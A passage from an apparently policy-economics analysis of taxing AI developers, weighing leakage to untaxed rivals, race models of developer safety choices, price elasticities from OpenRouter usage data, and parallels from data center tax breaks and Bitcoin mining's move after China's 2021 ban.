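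If the untaxed developers are as risky as the taxed ones, the break-even leakage rate is 100%. The tax then reduces risk by 150 units in the first case and 120 in the second, and even 90% leakage would leave a small gain. If the untaxed developers are ten times as risky, leakage above 10% increases total risk. Whether a given leakage rate is too high therefore depends on the relative risk of the two groups. Economists have measured leakage for carbon prices, but relative risk is harder to estimate because safety ratings grade developers' practices and don't measure harm per token.

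Two adjustments can change the answer. Both risks should describe the work that moves, and if Mowshowitz is right that a usage tax mostly discourages harmless tasks, both are close to zero for most of it. The other adjustment concerns the work that stays. If the tax squeezes safety budgets and raises the risk of each remaining unit by *d*, and the taxed firms did *Q* units before the tax, the calculation becomes

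$$\text{change in risk} = A(RL - r) + d(Q - A)$$

In the example, the taxed developers still sell 800 trillion tokens. With 25% leakage to rivals three times as risky, the tax reduces risk by 50 units, and a rise of just over 6% in the taxed developers' own risk per token would cancel that reduction. With no leakage, the rise would have to be 25%.

### What a race adds

The break-even condition treats risk as proportional to volume, so twice as many tokens means twice the risk. This makes sense for fraud or cyberattacks that people commit with a model's help, but less so for the risk that developers racing each other will build something they can't control.

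*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's level, however close the other firm is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger grows with the gap between the most capable system and the progress of safety work. In both models, a customer who switches from the leader to the runner-up adds no danger unless the switch changes how fast a developer advances the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached.

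A tax on the leader alone can slow the frontier only until the rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and the tax halves its pace while the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after a year. The frontier is then six months behind where it would have been without the tax, which gives safety researchers six more months, but the untaxed rival now sets the pace. However heavy the tax, it can delay the frontier by no more than the original lead. A tax on both developers would not have this limit.

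This arithmetic leaves out how careful the developers are, which may depend on the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a choice. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

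Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to cut corners as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, and the two are equal when

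$$s - \Delta = (1 - e)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can be only so safe before the runner-up would skimp on safety to overtake it. If the lead is larger than the enmity (how much each developer dislikes the other winning), the leader can be completely safe.

Now put a cost on the leader alone. The table starts from a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8.

| Capability the leader loses to the tax | Who leads, and by how much | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
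|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Taxed team, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | Taxed team, by 0.3 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | Neither | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Untaxed team, by 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.0 | Untaxed team, by 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |

A modest tax on the leading team makes the race more dangerous, as critics fear, and the danger peaks when the tax brings the teams level. Beyond that point the danger falls, because the untaxed team gains a lead that it can use to take precautions. The last row depends on the assumption that both teams judge the danger correctly. If the untaxed team thought disaster unlikely, it might use its lead for something else. A tax of 0.1 on both teams would leave the lead, and the 50% risk, unchanged.

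Taxing only safe developers looks less harmful in another model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In this model, developers race for a prize and copy whichever approach earns the most. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe ones work *k* times as fast but risk, with probability *p*, a disaster that wipes out their gains. If the race will end soon and the prize is much larger than everyday earnings, safe behavior spreads without intervention when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). When *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*, developers as a group do better by being unsafe. Between the two thresholds, everyone ends up unsafe although all would do better if everyone were safe. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this happens at disaster risks from 33% to 78%.

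Neither threshold includes the cost of precautions, because that cost is trivial next to the prize. A tax that safe developers paid out of their earnings without slowing down would be trivial too. If the tax slowed them by 10%, *k* would rise to 1.67 and the top of the trap would move from 78% to 80%. When the prize is distant, everyday earnings matter more, so a tax on safe developers alone would hurt them more.

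*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) finds that slowing one developer reduces risk, though not by much. In its illustrative scenario, three labs each put half their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the others cut theirs to 35% of compute, and the chance falls to 57%. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 6%. The result contrasts with that of Armstrong and colleagues because Gan's model holds safety spending fixed and treats every lab's research as adding danger, so less research by any lab lowers the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and its caution depends on its lead.

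Gan also finds that a fourth lab would push research from 50% of compute to the model's maximum of 95%. A tax could have that effect if it freed enough chips and customers for another developer to reach the frontier. Because labs divide compute between research and customers, a tax on sold tokens would make serving customers less attractive relative to untaxed research, but it would also shrink the revenue that pays for research. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so the model can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

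*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to modeling a compute tax. In its model, developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety, and better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if performance gains reduce safety enough. In the paper's main example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, and the threshold is a 1% loss of safety for each 1% gain in performance. Halving all compute raises a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by about 19% if the loss is 1.5%, but lowers them by about 16% if it is 0.5%.

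The effects of charging developers different prices for compute are harder to judge. Jensen and colleagues think performance and safety are more likely than not to conflict strongly. In that case, cheap compute for the weaker developer closes the gap and encourages both to cut corners, and a tax on the stronger developer would close the gap too. But when developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, cheap compute often improves safety more if it goes to the less worried one, because that developer feels less pressure and the worried one doesn't respond by taking big risks. So a tax that handicaps the more careful developer does not always make the outcome worse. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims on many numerical cases but did not prove them.

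A profit tax might make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits. In the example above, a team gets 1 if it wins and 0.2 if its rival does. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams value each dollar given away at 60 cents. Winning is now worth 0.8 and losing 0.4. Because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins. An American profit tax would not cover Chinese developers, who would probably value the US Treasury's spending at less than 60 cents on the dollar.

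There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In the laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that a taxed developer might cut back on safety after losing its lead, though the players weren't running companies.

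### Whether a lead is worth protecting

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri challenges the idea that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that doing so makes sense only if the rules slow developers substantially, the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and coming first adds more security than hurried development takes away.

Abiri finds little sign that a lead in AI lasts. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to know-how spreading through published models and researchers who change jobs, and to the falling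 cost of matching older models.

A tax that shortens a lead does less lasting damage if leads disappear within months anyway. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small lead is itself dangerous, and even a light tax can put the rival ahead. The figures are also from early 2025, and some of the narrowing reflects the limits of the tests. The gap on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year when the best models were nearing the maximum score.

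*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, held by advocates of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so restraint can be in a country's own interest. Abiri describes something like this in China, where regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments. If each country drops rules because the other might, the gap between them stays the same and both are less safe.

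Abiri's argument is stronger for safety rules than for taxes. The benefit of requiring developers to test their models can outweigh the harm from some development shifting to less safe developers. A tax makes AI safer only if it discourages dangerous work or the government spends the revenue on safety. Casar's jobs program may be worth having, but it would not make any model safer.

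## Market data on how readily customers switch models

The break-even calculation depends on how many customers a tax would push to other suppliers. Economists describe this response with a price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A 10% price increase cuts sales by about 6% at an elasticity of 0.7 and by about 17% at an elasticity of 2. Several researchers have estimated elasticities for AI models from purchase records, though none studied a tax.

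### Where the data come from

Most of the records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Customers can swap one model for another by changing a few characters of code, and they pay the model's list price plus a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the marketplace processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion a week a year earlier.

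OpenRouter is useful to researchers because it publishes token counts for each model. But its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, who chose a service built for easy switching. Nagle and Yue (2025) put its share of the inference market at just under 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more established companies.

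### How customers respond to price

Developers usually keep a model's launch price, so researchers have few price changes to study. Better models also tend to cost more and sell more, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Demirer and colleagues get around this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A model can have more than 20 such hosts. Comparing hosts of one model on the same day, and allowing for each host's usual popularity, they estimate an elasticity of 1.11. If customers cared only about price, they would all go to the cheapest host and the elasticity would be far higher, so speed, reliability or trust must matter too. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so the estimate doesn't only reflect customers' own choices. It is most relevant to an origin-based tax, under which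 a customer could buy the same model from a host abroad.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an honors thesis at New York University, studies switching between different models. Lisk groups models by developer and price tier, because the prices of individual models barely change, and finds an elasticity of 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market. Customers who switch mostly stay with the same kind of model. If the price of a closed product (one whose developer keeps the weights private) rises by 10%, use of a typical closed rival rises by about 1.3% and use of a typical open-weight product by less than 0.1%.

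Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, have the longest record, from February 2024 to October 2026, though their price estimates stop in May 2026. They find an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median model version. They suggest this is too low, because a profit-seeking developer facing an elasticity below 1 would raise its price, selling less but earning more. Their other methods, such as working backward from developers' profit margins, give values up to about 2.

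Discounts on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 provide a more direct test. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, on July 9. From July 27 to August 14, customers paid up to 60% less for Terra and up to 90% less for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Adjusted for Sol's growth, these increases imply price elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

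The end of the discount is the closer comparison to a tax, because both raise prices. OpenRouter's half-price offer on Terra and Luna ended on August 14, which doubled the price of both models. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more of them per day than the average during the sale. Use may have been higher still in the sale's last days, but customers did not leave in large numbers when the price rose.

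| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Sales lost if the price rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | 10% |
| Lisk | Groups of models, by developer and price tier | 0.78 to 1.10 | 7% to 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individual model versions | 0.7 to about 2 | 6% to 17% |
| OpenRouter's discounts | Two new models before and during a sale | 1.1 to 1.8 | 10% to 16% |

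Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change. But customers choose again often. The median frontier version loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other developers. A customer who wouldn't leave Anthropic over a 3% price increase today would still see the tax in the price the next time a rival released a good model.

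### The move to open-weight and Chinese models

In 2025, most OpenRouter customers paid for closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers started using a cheap closed coding model from xAI. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average, though they cost about six times as much as open ones.

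In 2026, Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, overtook American ones on the OpenRouter marketplace. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of the marketplace's 127 trillion tokens in the week of September 7, and American models 21.8 trillion. A month later, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of 172 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The October count assigns 39% of tokens to neither country, so it probably understates the American share.

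American companies switched too. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens US companies bought through OpenRouter, three times the share in mid-January. An article by Xu Chao on the same site, drawing on CNBC, gives a lower peak of 46%, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Its examples include Lindy, an AI startup that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

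This is hard to reconcile with Lisk's finding that few customers cross between closed and open models, unless customers switched for reasons other than price changes. Lisk's data end in February 2026, before most of the shift. The most likely explanation is that Chinese models became good enough for more jobs. Xu reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, came within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark for AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. A much cheaper model that has become good enough gives customers a much stronger reason to switch than a 3% increase in their current bill.

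Token counts exaggerate how much business American developers have lost. Xu quotes an OpenRouter analyst who says the leading Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. On the October figures, American models would earn about twice as much revenue as Chinese ones if American tokens cost ten times as much on average, and about half as much if they cost two and a half times as much.

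Customers can buy access to some Chinese models from American companies such as Together AI, which host open-weight models. A tax on sales or data centers in the United States could apply to those companies.

### Why so many buyers pay several times more

Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, but closed models aren't always expensive. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $30, Terra at $15 and Luna at $6 (Willison, 2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) confirms that OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80% at the end of July, to $12 and $1.20. Luna now costs less than DeepSeek's V4-Flash at peak hours.

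Customers who pay the higher prices get a more capable model. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on the private questions, so public scores may overstate open models' capabilities.

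Zhang and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of what such a lead is worth. For two models, A and B, that are alike in other respects, it says

$$\ln\frac{s_A}{s_B} = 2.74\,(k_A - k_B) - \lambda \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where *s* is a model's share of tokens, *p* is its price, *k* is its capability on a scale built from benchmark scores, and *λ* is the strength of the response to price, somewhere between 0.7 and 2. The best models gained about 1.03 points a year on this scale, so a four-month lead is about 0.34 points. If *λ* is 0.7, a model with that lead can charge 3.8 times as much as its rival and still sell as many tokens. If *λ* is 2, it can charge 1.6 times as much. Fable 5.2's premium over Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly what the least price-sensitive estimate predicts.

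By the same equation, if a tax makes only the leading developer raise its price by 3%, that developer loses as many customers as it would by falling three to eight days behind.

Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers valued capability nearly six times as much in programming as in trivia. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace, similarly argues that a few dollars of tokens from an expensive model hardly matter if the generated code saves a programmer an hour. Under a tax, American developers should therefore lose more routine work than difficult work, which fits Mowshowitz's point about harmless tasks.

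But a tax would not lead most of these buyers to switch models. The customers most likely to switch are those who get nearly equal value from a closed model and an open one, and average prices are a poor guide to how many of them there are. The 2026 shift suggests there are now more of them.

### A revenue tax and a per-token tax compared

The table applies two taxes to output prices, assuming sellers pass on the full amount. One takes 3% of revenue, as Amodei suggested. The other charges 50 cents per million tokens, the top of Cuban's range.

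| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Price with a 3% revenue tax | Price with a 50-cent tax | Increase from the 50-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40.00 | $41.20 | $40.50 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $12.00 | $12.36 | $12.50 | 4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $10.00 | $10.30 | $10.50 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak hours | Open | $1.32 | $1.36 | $1.82 | 38% |
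| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $1.20 | $1.24 | $1.70 | 42% |
| A model at 50 cents | Either | $0.50 | $0.52 | $1.00 | 100% |

Even if the revenue tax applies to American developers alone, their prices rise by only 3% relative to other developers' prices. Ordinary price changes are much bigger. The investor Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 in July, so its successor was 20% cheaper.

With a 50-cent tax on every provider, Fable 5.2 would go from costing 30 times as much as V4-Flash to 22 times as much. If the tax exempts open-weight models, as Cuban proposes, Fable 5.2's price barely changes, but Luna goes from slightly cheaper than V4-Flash to 29% more expensive. With an elasticity between 0.7 and 2, Luna would lose 22% to 50% of its sales, while Fable 5.2 would lose 1% to 2%. The exemption would do the most harm to the cheap American models that compete most directly with Chinese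 ones.

The per-token tax is much heavier if it also counts input. Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, reread their earlier work at each step, and sellers charge very little for this rereading. OpenRouter attributes 79% of its November tokens to agents, up from 19% a year earlier.

Suppose an agent running on Luna rereads a million stored tokens at 2 cents per million, takes in 100,000 new ones at 20 cents per million and writes 10,000, for a total of about 5 cents. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add half a cent if it covered only output, but 56 cents if it covered all tokens, making the job almost twelve times as expensive. On Sol, taxing all tokens would raise the price of the same job by 43%, from $1.30 to about $1.86. Any per-token tax therefore needs to specify whether it covers stored input, and that choice could matter more than the rate.

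### From lost sales to leakage

Suppose a 3% revenue tax applied to every closed developer and to no open-weight model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all raise their prices, so customers would save nothing by moving from one to another. If taxed models had half the market, Zhang and colleagues' equation implies that their combined sales would fall by 1% to 3%. Lisk's estimates imply a fall of only about 0.4%, because so few customers switch to open models. Elasticities of 0.7 to 2 would imply that each taxed model loses 2% to 6% of its sales, but this is too high because they describe a model whose price rises while its rivals' prices stay the same.

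If taxed developers sell 1,000 trillion tokens a month, they would lose between 4 trillion and 30 trillion. The leakage rate depends on what happens to those tokens, and the studies provide little evidence on that. Zhang and colleagues' equation divides a fixed total among the available models, so every token that one model loses goes to another, and leakage is 100% by assumption. Lisk assumes that half of the market lies outside the models in the data, which implies that about 18% of the lost tokens go to open-weight models. Under Lisk's alternative assumption of a third, the figure is 30%.

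In the earlier example, where untaxed developers were three times as risky, the break-even leakage rate was one third. Lisk's figures are below that rate and Zhang and colleagues' figure is above it, but both reflect how the researchers set up their equations more than how customers behaved. The elasticities support the narrower claim that a 3% tax would move few tokens in either direction.

### What this says about large companies

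Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data, and so are consumer products such as ChatGPT. YipitData, a firm that sells market data, found that OpenRouter customers had moved to cheaper models much faster than others. On Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one.

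Large companies have reasons not to switch models. MIT Sloan, reporting on Nagle's research, estimates that switching to open models wherever they make sense could save customers about $25 billion a year, in a market of a little over $35 billion. Nagle attributes companies' reluctance partly to misconceptions and partly to the cost of changing models, which the estimate leaves out. A company that has tested one model on thousands of its own documents, for example, would have to repeat the work for another. Regulated industries also seem slower to change. Xu reports that Claude and ChatGPT remained the most used models on LaunchLemonade, a platform for such industries, although GLM 5.2 had entered the top five.

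This makes the OpenRouter elasticities more likely to overstate than understate how quickly large companies would react to a small tax. Over several years, they could instead understate the reaction, because the cost of testing a new model doesn't grow in proportion to how much a company uses it. A startup that spends $10,000 a year on Fable 5.2 would save $300 by avoiding a 3% tax, which wouldn't pay for a day of an engineer's time. A bank that spends $100 million would save $3 million a year, enough to pay for a team to make the switch. The bank could also more easily refuse to pay the extra 3%, in which case Anthropic would absorb the tax and the bank wouldn't switch.

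## Evidence from data centers, Bitcoin mining and chips

Data centers and Bitcoin mining offer some evidence on how readily operators would move their machines to escape a tax like Wyden's or Salinas's. Since the late 2000s, US states have competed for data centers with tax exemptions, and a few have withdrawn theirs. Bitcoin mining needs little besides computers and electricity, and China hosted almost half of it when it banned the industry in 2021.

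### Virginia's exemption

Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data center capacity, more than any other market, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a review by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Data centers that invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs pay no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and other hardware. This saved them about $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Withdrawing the exemption would raise their costs much as a new tax would, so the exemption's effect on where companies build is a rough guide to how a tax might affect that choice.

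An earlier review, JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), estimated that the exemption caused up to 90% of the economic activity at the data centers using it. The auditors calculated that the exemption was worth about 21% of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then looked up that percentage on a scale a researcher had built from incentives across the country. They did not track where companies went. The scale does not account for anything else that draws companies to Virginia, such as its fiber network and cheap power. The review's estimate of 7,665 extra jobs a year is based on the 90% figure. If the true share were 45%, the exemption would have created about half as many jobs.

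Taken at face value, the estimate implies that data centers are extremely mobile. If losing the exemption raised costs by 21% and left only a tenth of the activity, the elasticity would be about 12, compared with 0.7 to 2 for customers choosing among AI models. At that elasticity, a tax that added 2% to costs in Virginia alone would drive away about a fifth of the activity. But the estimate is for companies choosing between American states, and a federal tax would apply in all of them.

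The rest of the case depends on what companies say. In 2019, every data center representative told JLARC that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. In nearly 40 interviews with 12 companies and developers for JLARC's 2024 review, company representatives called the exemption a key consideration. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) reports that industry experts and observers believe many developers would stop considering Virginia without it. These people know how companies choose sites, but the companies also stand to save a lot of money if legislators believe them. JLARC acknowledged in 2019 that nobody can verify executives' motives, and in 2024 that the exemption's importance cannot be determined precisely.

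Some of the 2024 findings suggest that a tax break does little to attract data centers to a poor site. In 2020, Virginia lowered the requirements for its tax break in economically distressed areas to 10 jobs and $75 million, but very few data centers qualified. Many of these areas lack high-voltage power lines or large, flat plots of land. Microsoft chose rural Mecklenburg County mainly because the county had a suitable site ready. In Loudoun County, the center of the industry, data centers provide 31% of local tax revenue, so companies are willing to pay a lot of tax to be there.

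Thirty-four states now exempt data centers from sales tax, and four more have no sales tax. Among the main US markets, only those in California and northern New Jersey lack an exemption, and JLARC finds both small for markets so close to Silicon Valley and New York's financial center. This is the best evidence in either review that taxes affect where companies build, but it is weak because land and electricity are also expensive in both places.

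### Washington State's lapse

In December 2007, Washington State's attorney general ruled that data centers did not qualify for a sales tax break for manufacturers. Microsoft and Yahoo stopped building data centers in the small town of Quincy, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Migrates Azure, Citing Tax Laws*. ProPublica reports that Yahoo warned lawmakers it might move to Oregon, which has no sales tax. In August 2009, Microsoft announced that it would move Azure, its new cloud computing service, from Quincy to San Antonio. Azure still needed thousands of servers, which Washington would have taxed at 7.9%, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Quincy's Gain*.

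Washington's legislature created a new tax exemption for data centers in 2010, let it lapse in mid-2011 and restored it in 2012. *Data Center Equipment* (2016), by the state's legislative auditor, JLARC, notes that a data center begun during the nine-month gap does not qualify. During the lapse, Oregon won new projects from Apple, NetApp and Adobe, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Washington State Passes Data Center Tax Breaks*.

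Washington's experience is better evidence than Virginia's interviews because it is based on what companies did, but it covers only a handful of cases and has no comparison group. The recession of 2008 and 2009 gave Microsoft and Yahoo another reason to stop building. They also had a reason to stop publicly while legislators were deciding whether to help them. A company that expects an exemption to return can wait, so a short lapse probably reduces construction during those months by more than a permanent tax of the same size would.

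Microsoft was able to move Azure within months because it already had a data center in San Antonio, which had opened the previous September. It kept using its data centers in Quincy, and according to ProPublica, it is the largest beneficiary of Washington's tax break.

### The changes of 2026

Washington has since narrowed its exemption, which operators can no longer use from July 1, 2026 when they replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). The change affects existing data centers, whose buildings can't be moved. But operators replace servers about every five years, and each time they can put the new ones in another state.

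Virginia went further in June 2026 and approved the first statewide US tax tied to data centers' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). Lawmakers capped the tax and kept the sales tax exemption, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026).

Keeping the sales tax exemption matters because it can be worth about as much as an electricity tax would cost. JLARC estimates that a typical building that costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip initially saves $9 million to $15.5 million in sales tax. If operators replaced equipment every five years and saved as much each time, the exemption would be worth $1.8 million to $3.1 million a year. A charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the rate in Salinas's federal bill, would cost a building drawing a steady 25 megawatts about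 $2.2 million a year. A state tax at that rate would roughly cancel the exemption, leaving operators no worse off than other companies that buy equipment.

It will be hard to tell whether Virginia's tax drives data centers away. Investment by data centers using the exemption rose 52%, from $32.0 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $48.6 billion in 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation (2026). If growth slowed to 40%, we couldn't tell from Virginia's figures alone whether the tax was responsible. Companies also plan over 15 to 20 years, and Khalil (2026), in *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise*, expects lawmakers to argue about the tax again in 2028. A company choosing a site now will care more about the tax it expects in the 2030s than about this year's.

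### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the latest transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are running.

On May 21, 2021, China's State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Within a month, the four provinces with about 90% of the country's mining, Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Sichuan, issued their own orders, and some ordered utilities to cut miners' power. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44% of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China just before the ban. By early July, the whole network's computing power had fallen by 45%, so nearly all the Chinese machines must have stopped in about six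 weeks. Some mining in China later resumed in secret.

*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) is the most careful study of where mining went after China's mining ban. It finds that electricity use in each of the four mining provinces fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, or about 5%, relative to other provinces. Chinese exports of mining machines to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar products, mostly because of the United States. American imports of the machines rose by 58% relative to similar goods, and the machines went mainly to states that already had mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

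Electricity use also rose in the five main US mining states, and only among businesses. To estimate leakage, George and colleagues analyze Chinese provinces and American states together and divide the American increase by the Chinese decrease. The middle row of the table is instead based on their separate estimates for each country.

| Gigawatt-hours a month | Fall in four Chinese provinces | Rise in five US states | Leakage rate |
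|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, countries analyzed together | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Electricity use, countries analyzed separately | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% |
| Fossil-fuel power, countries analyzed together | 5,684 | 2,130 | 37% |

The 44% seems at least as believable as the 31%. A fall of 6,768 gigawatt-hours a month equals a constant 9.3 gigawatts. De Vries and colleagues estimate that the entire Bitcoin network used about 13 gigawatts in May 2021, so China's 44% would be about 5.7 gigawatts. China also mined other cryptocurrencies, but they would have had to use a lot of electricity, about 3.6 gigawatts, to make up the difference. The separate estimate comes to 6.4 gigawatts.

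All three leakage rates leave out mining that moved to countries other than the United States. George and colleagues find little change in the other mining countries, whereas de Vries and colleagues say miners went mainly to Kazakhstan and the United States. The findings differ partly because de Vries and colleagues measure shares of the network, and every other country's share rises when China's disappears. They also put the network's electricity use at 13.4 gigawatts in August 2021, no lower than before the ban, which would suggest that other countries had replaced nearly all the mining China lost. But that figure is an estimate for the whole network, while the leakage rates are based on recorded electricity use.

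### Did the mining that moved get dirtier?

Dirtier electricity is a rough parallel to less careful developers. De Vries and colleagues matched Bitcoin miners' locations to the average mix of power plants in each place. They estimate that the renewable share of the network's electricity fell from 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, and that the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%, from 478 to 558 grams.

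Before the ban, many miners spent the rainy season in Sichuan and Yunnan, where hydropower was abundant, and the dry season in coal regions. The ban cut them off from that hydropower. Coal's share of the network's electricity also fell, from 39% to 30%, but much of the new coal-fired mining was in Kazakhstan. De Vries told Fortune (2022) that Kazakhstan's coal power is 50% more carbon-intensive than China's, partly because the plants are old and inefficient.

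If each kilowatt-hour emits 558 grams of CO2 instead of 478, the Bitcoin network's total emissions fall only if its electricity use drops by more than 14%. In early July 2021, with 45% of the network's computing power gone, the drop was well over 14%, but it would have shrunk below that once most of the lost mining had resumed elsewhere.

The 17% figure has weaknesses. The location data come from four groups of miners with 44% of the network's computing power, and some miners disguise where they are. The data are roughly consistent with the effect of an internet outage in Kazakhstan in January 2022, which cut the network's computing power by 15%, close to the 18% share the data gave that country. A bigger problem is that the figure is based on average power mixes. When miners left Yunnan, the hydropower they had used went to other customers, and coal plants burned less. George and colleagues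 measure such changes in generation directly and find that fossil fuels supplied the extra power for mining in both China and the United States. In the US mining states, coal plants more than 18 years old generated about 10% more than before. George and colleagues find a leakage rate of 37% for fossil-fuel power, only a little higher than the 31% for electricity. So the mining that moved to the United States was slightly dirtier at most, and the ban still reduced emissions.

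### How a tax on AI would differ

A ban makes a machine worthless where it is, so its owner gains by moving it to almost any place where it can earn something. A tax prompts a move only if it exceeds the cost of moving. Salinas's tax would cost a 100-megawatt data center about $88 million over ten years. Replacing the building, power supply and cooling costs roughly $10 million per megawatt, or about $1 billion. No operator would abandon a working site to avoid that tax, though it might build its next one elsewhere.

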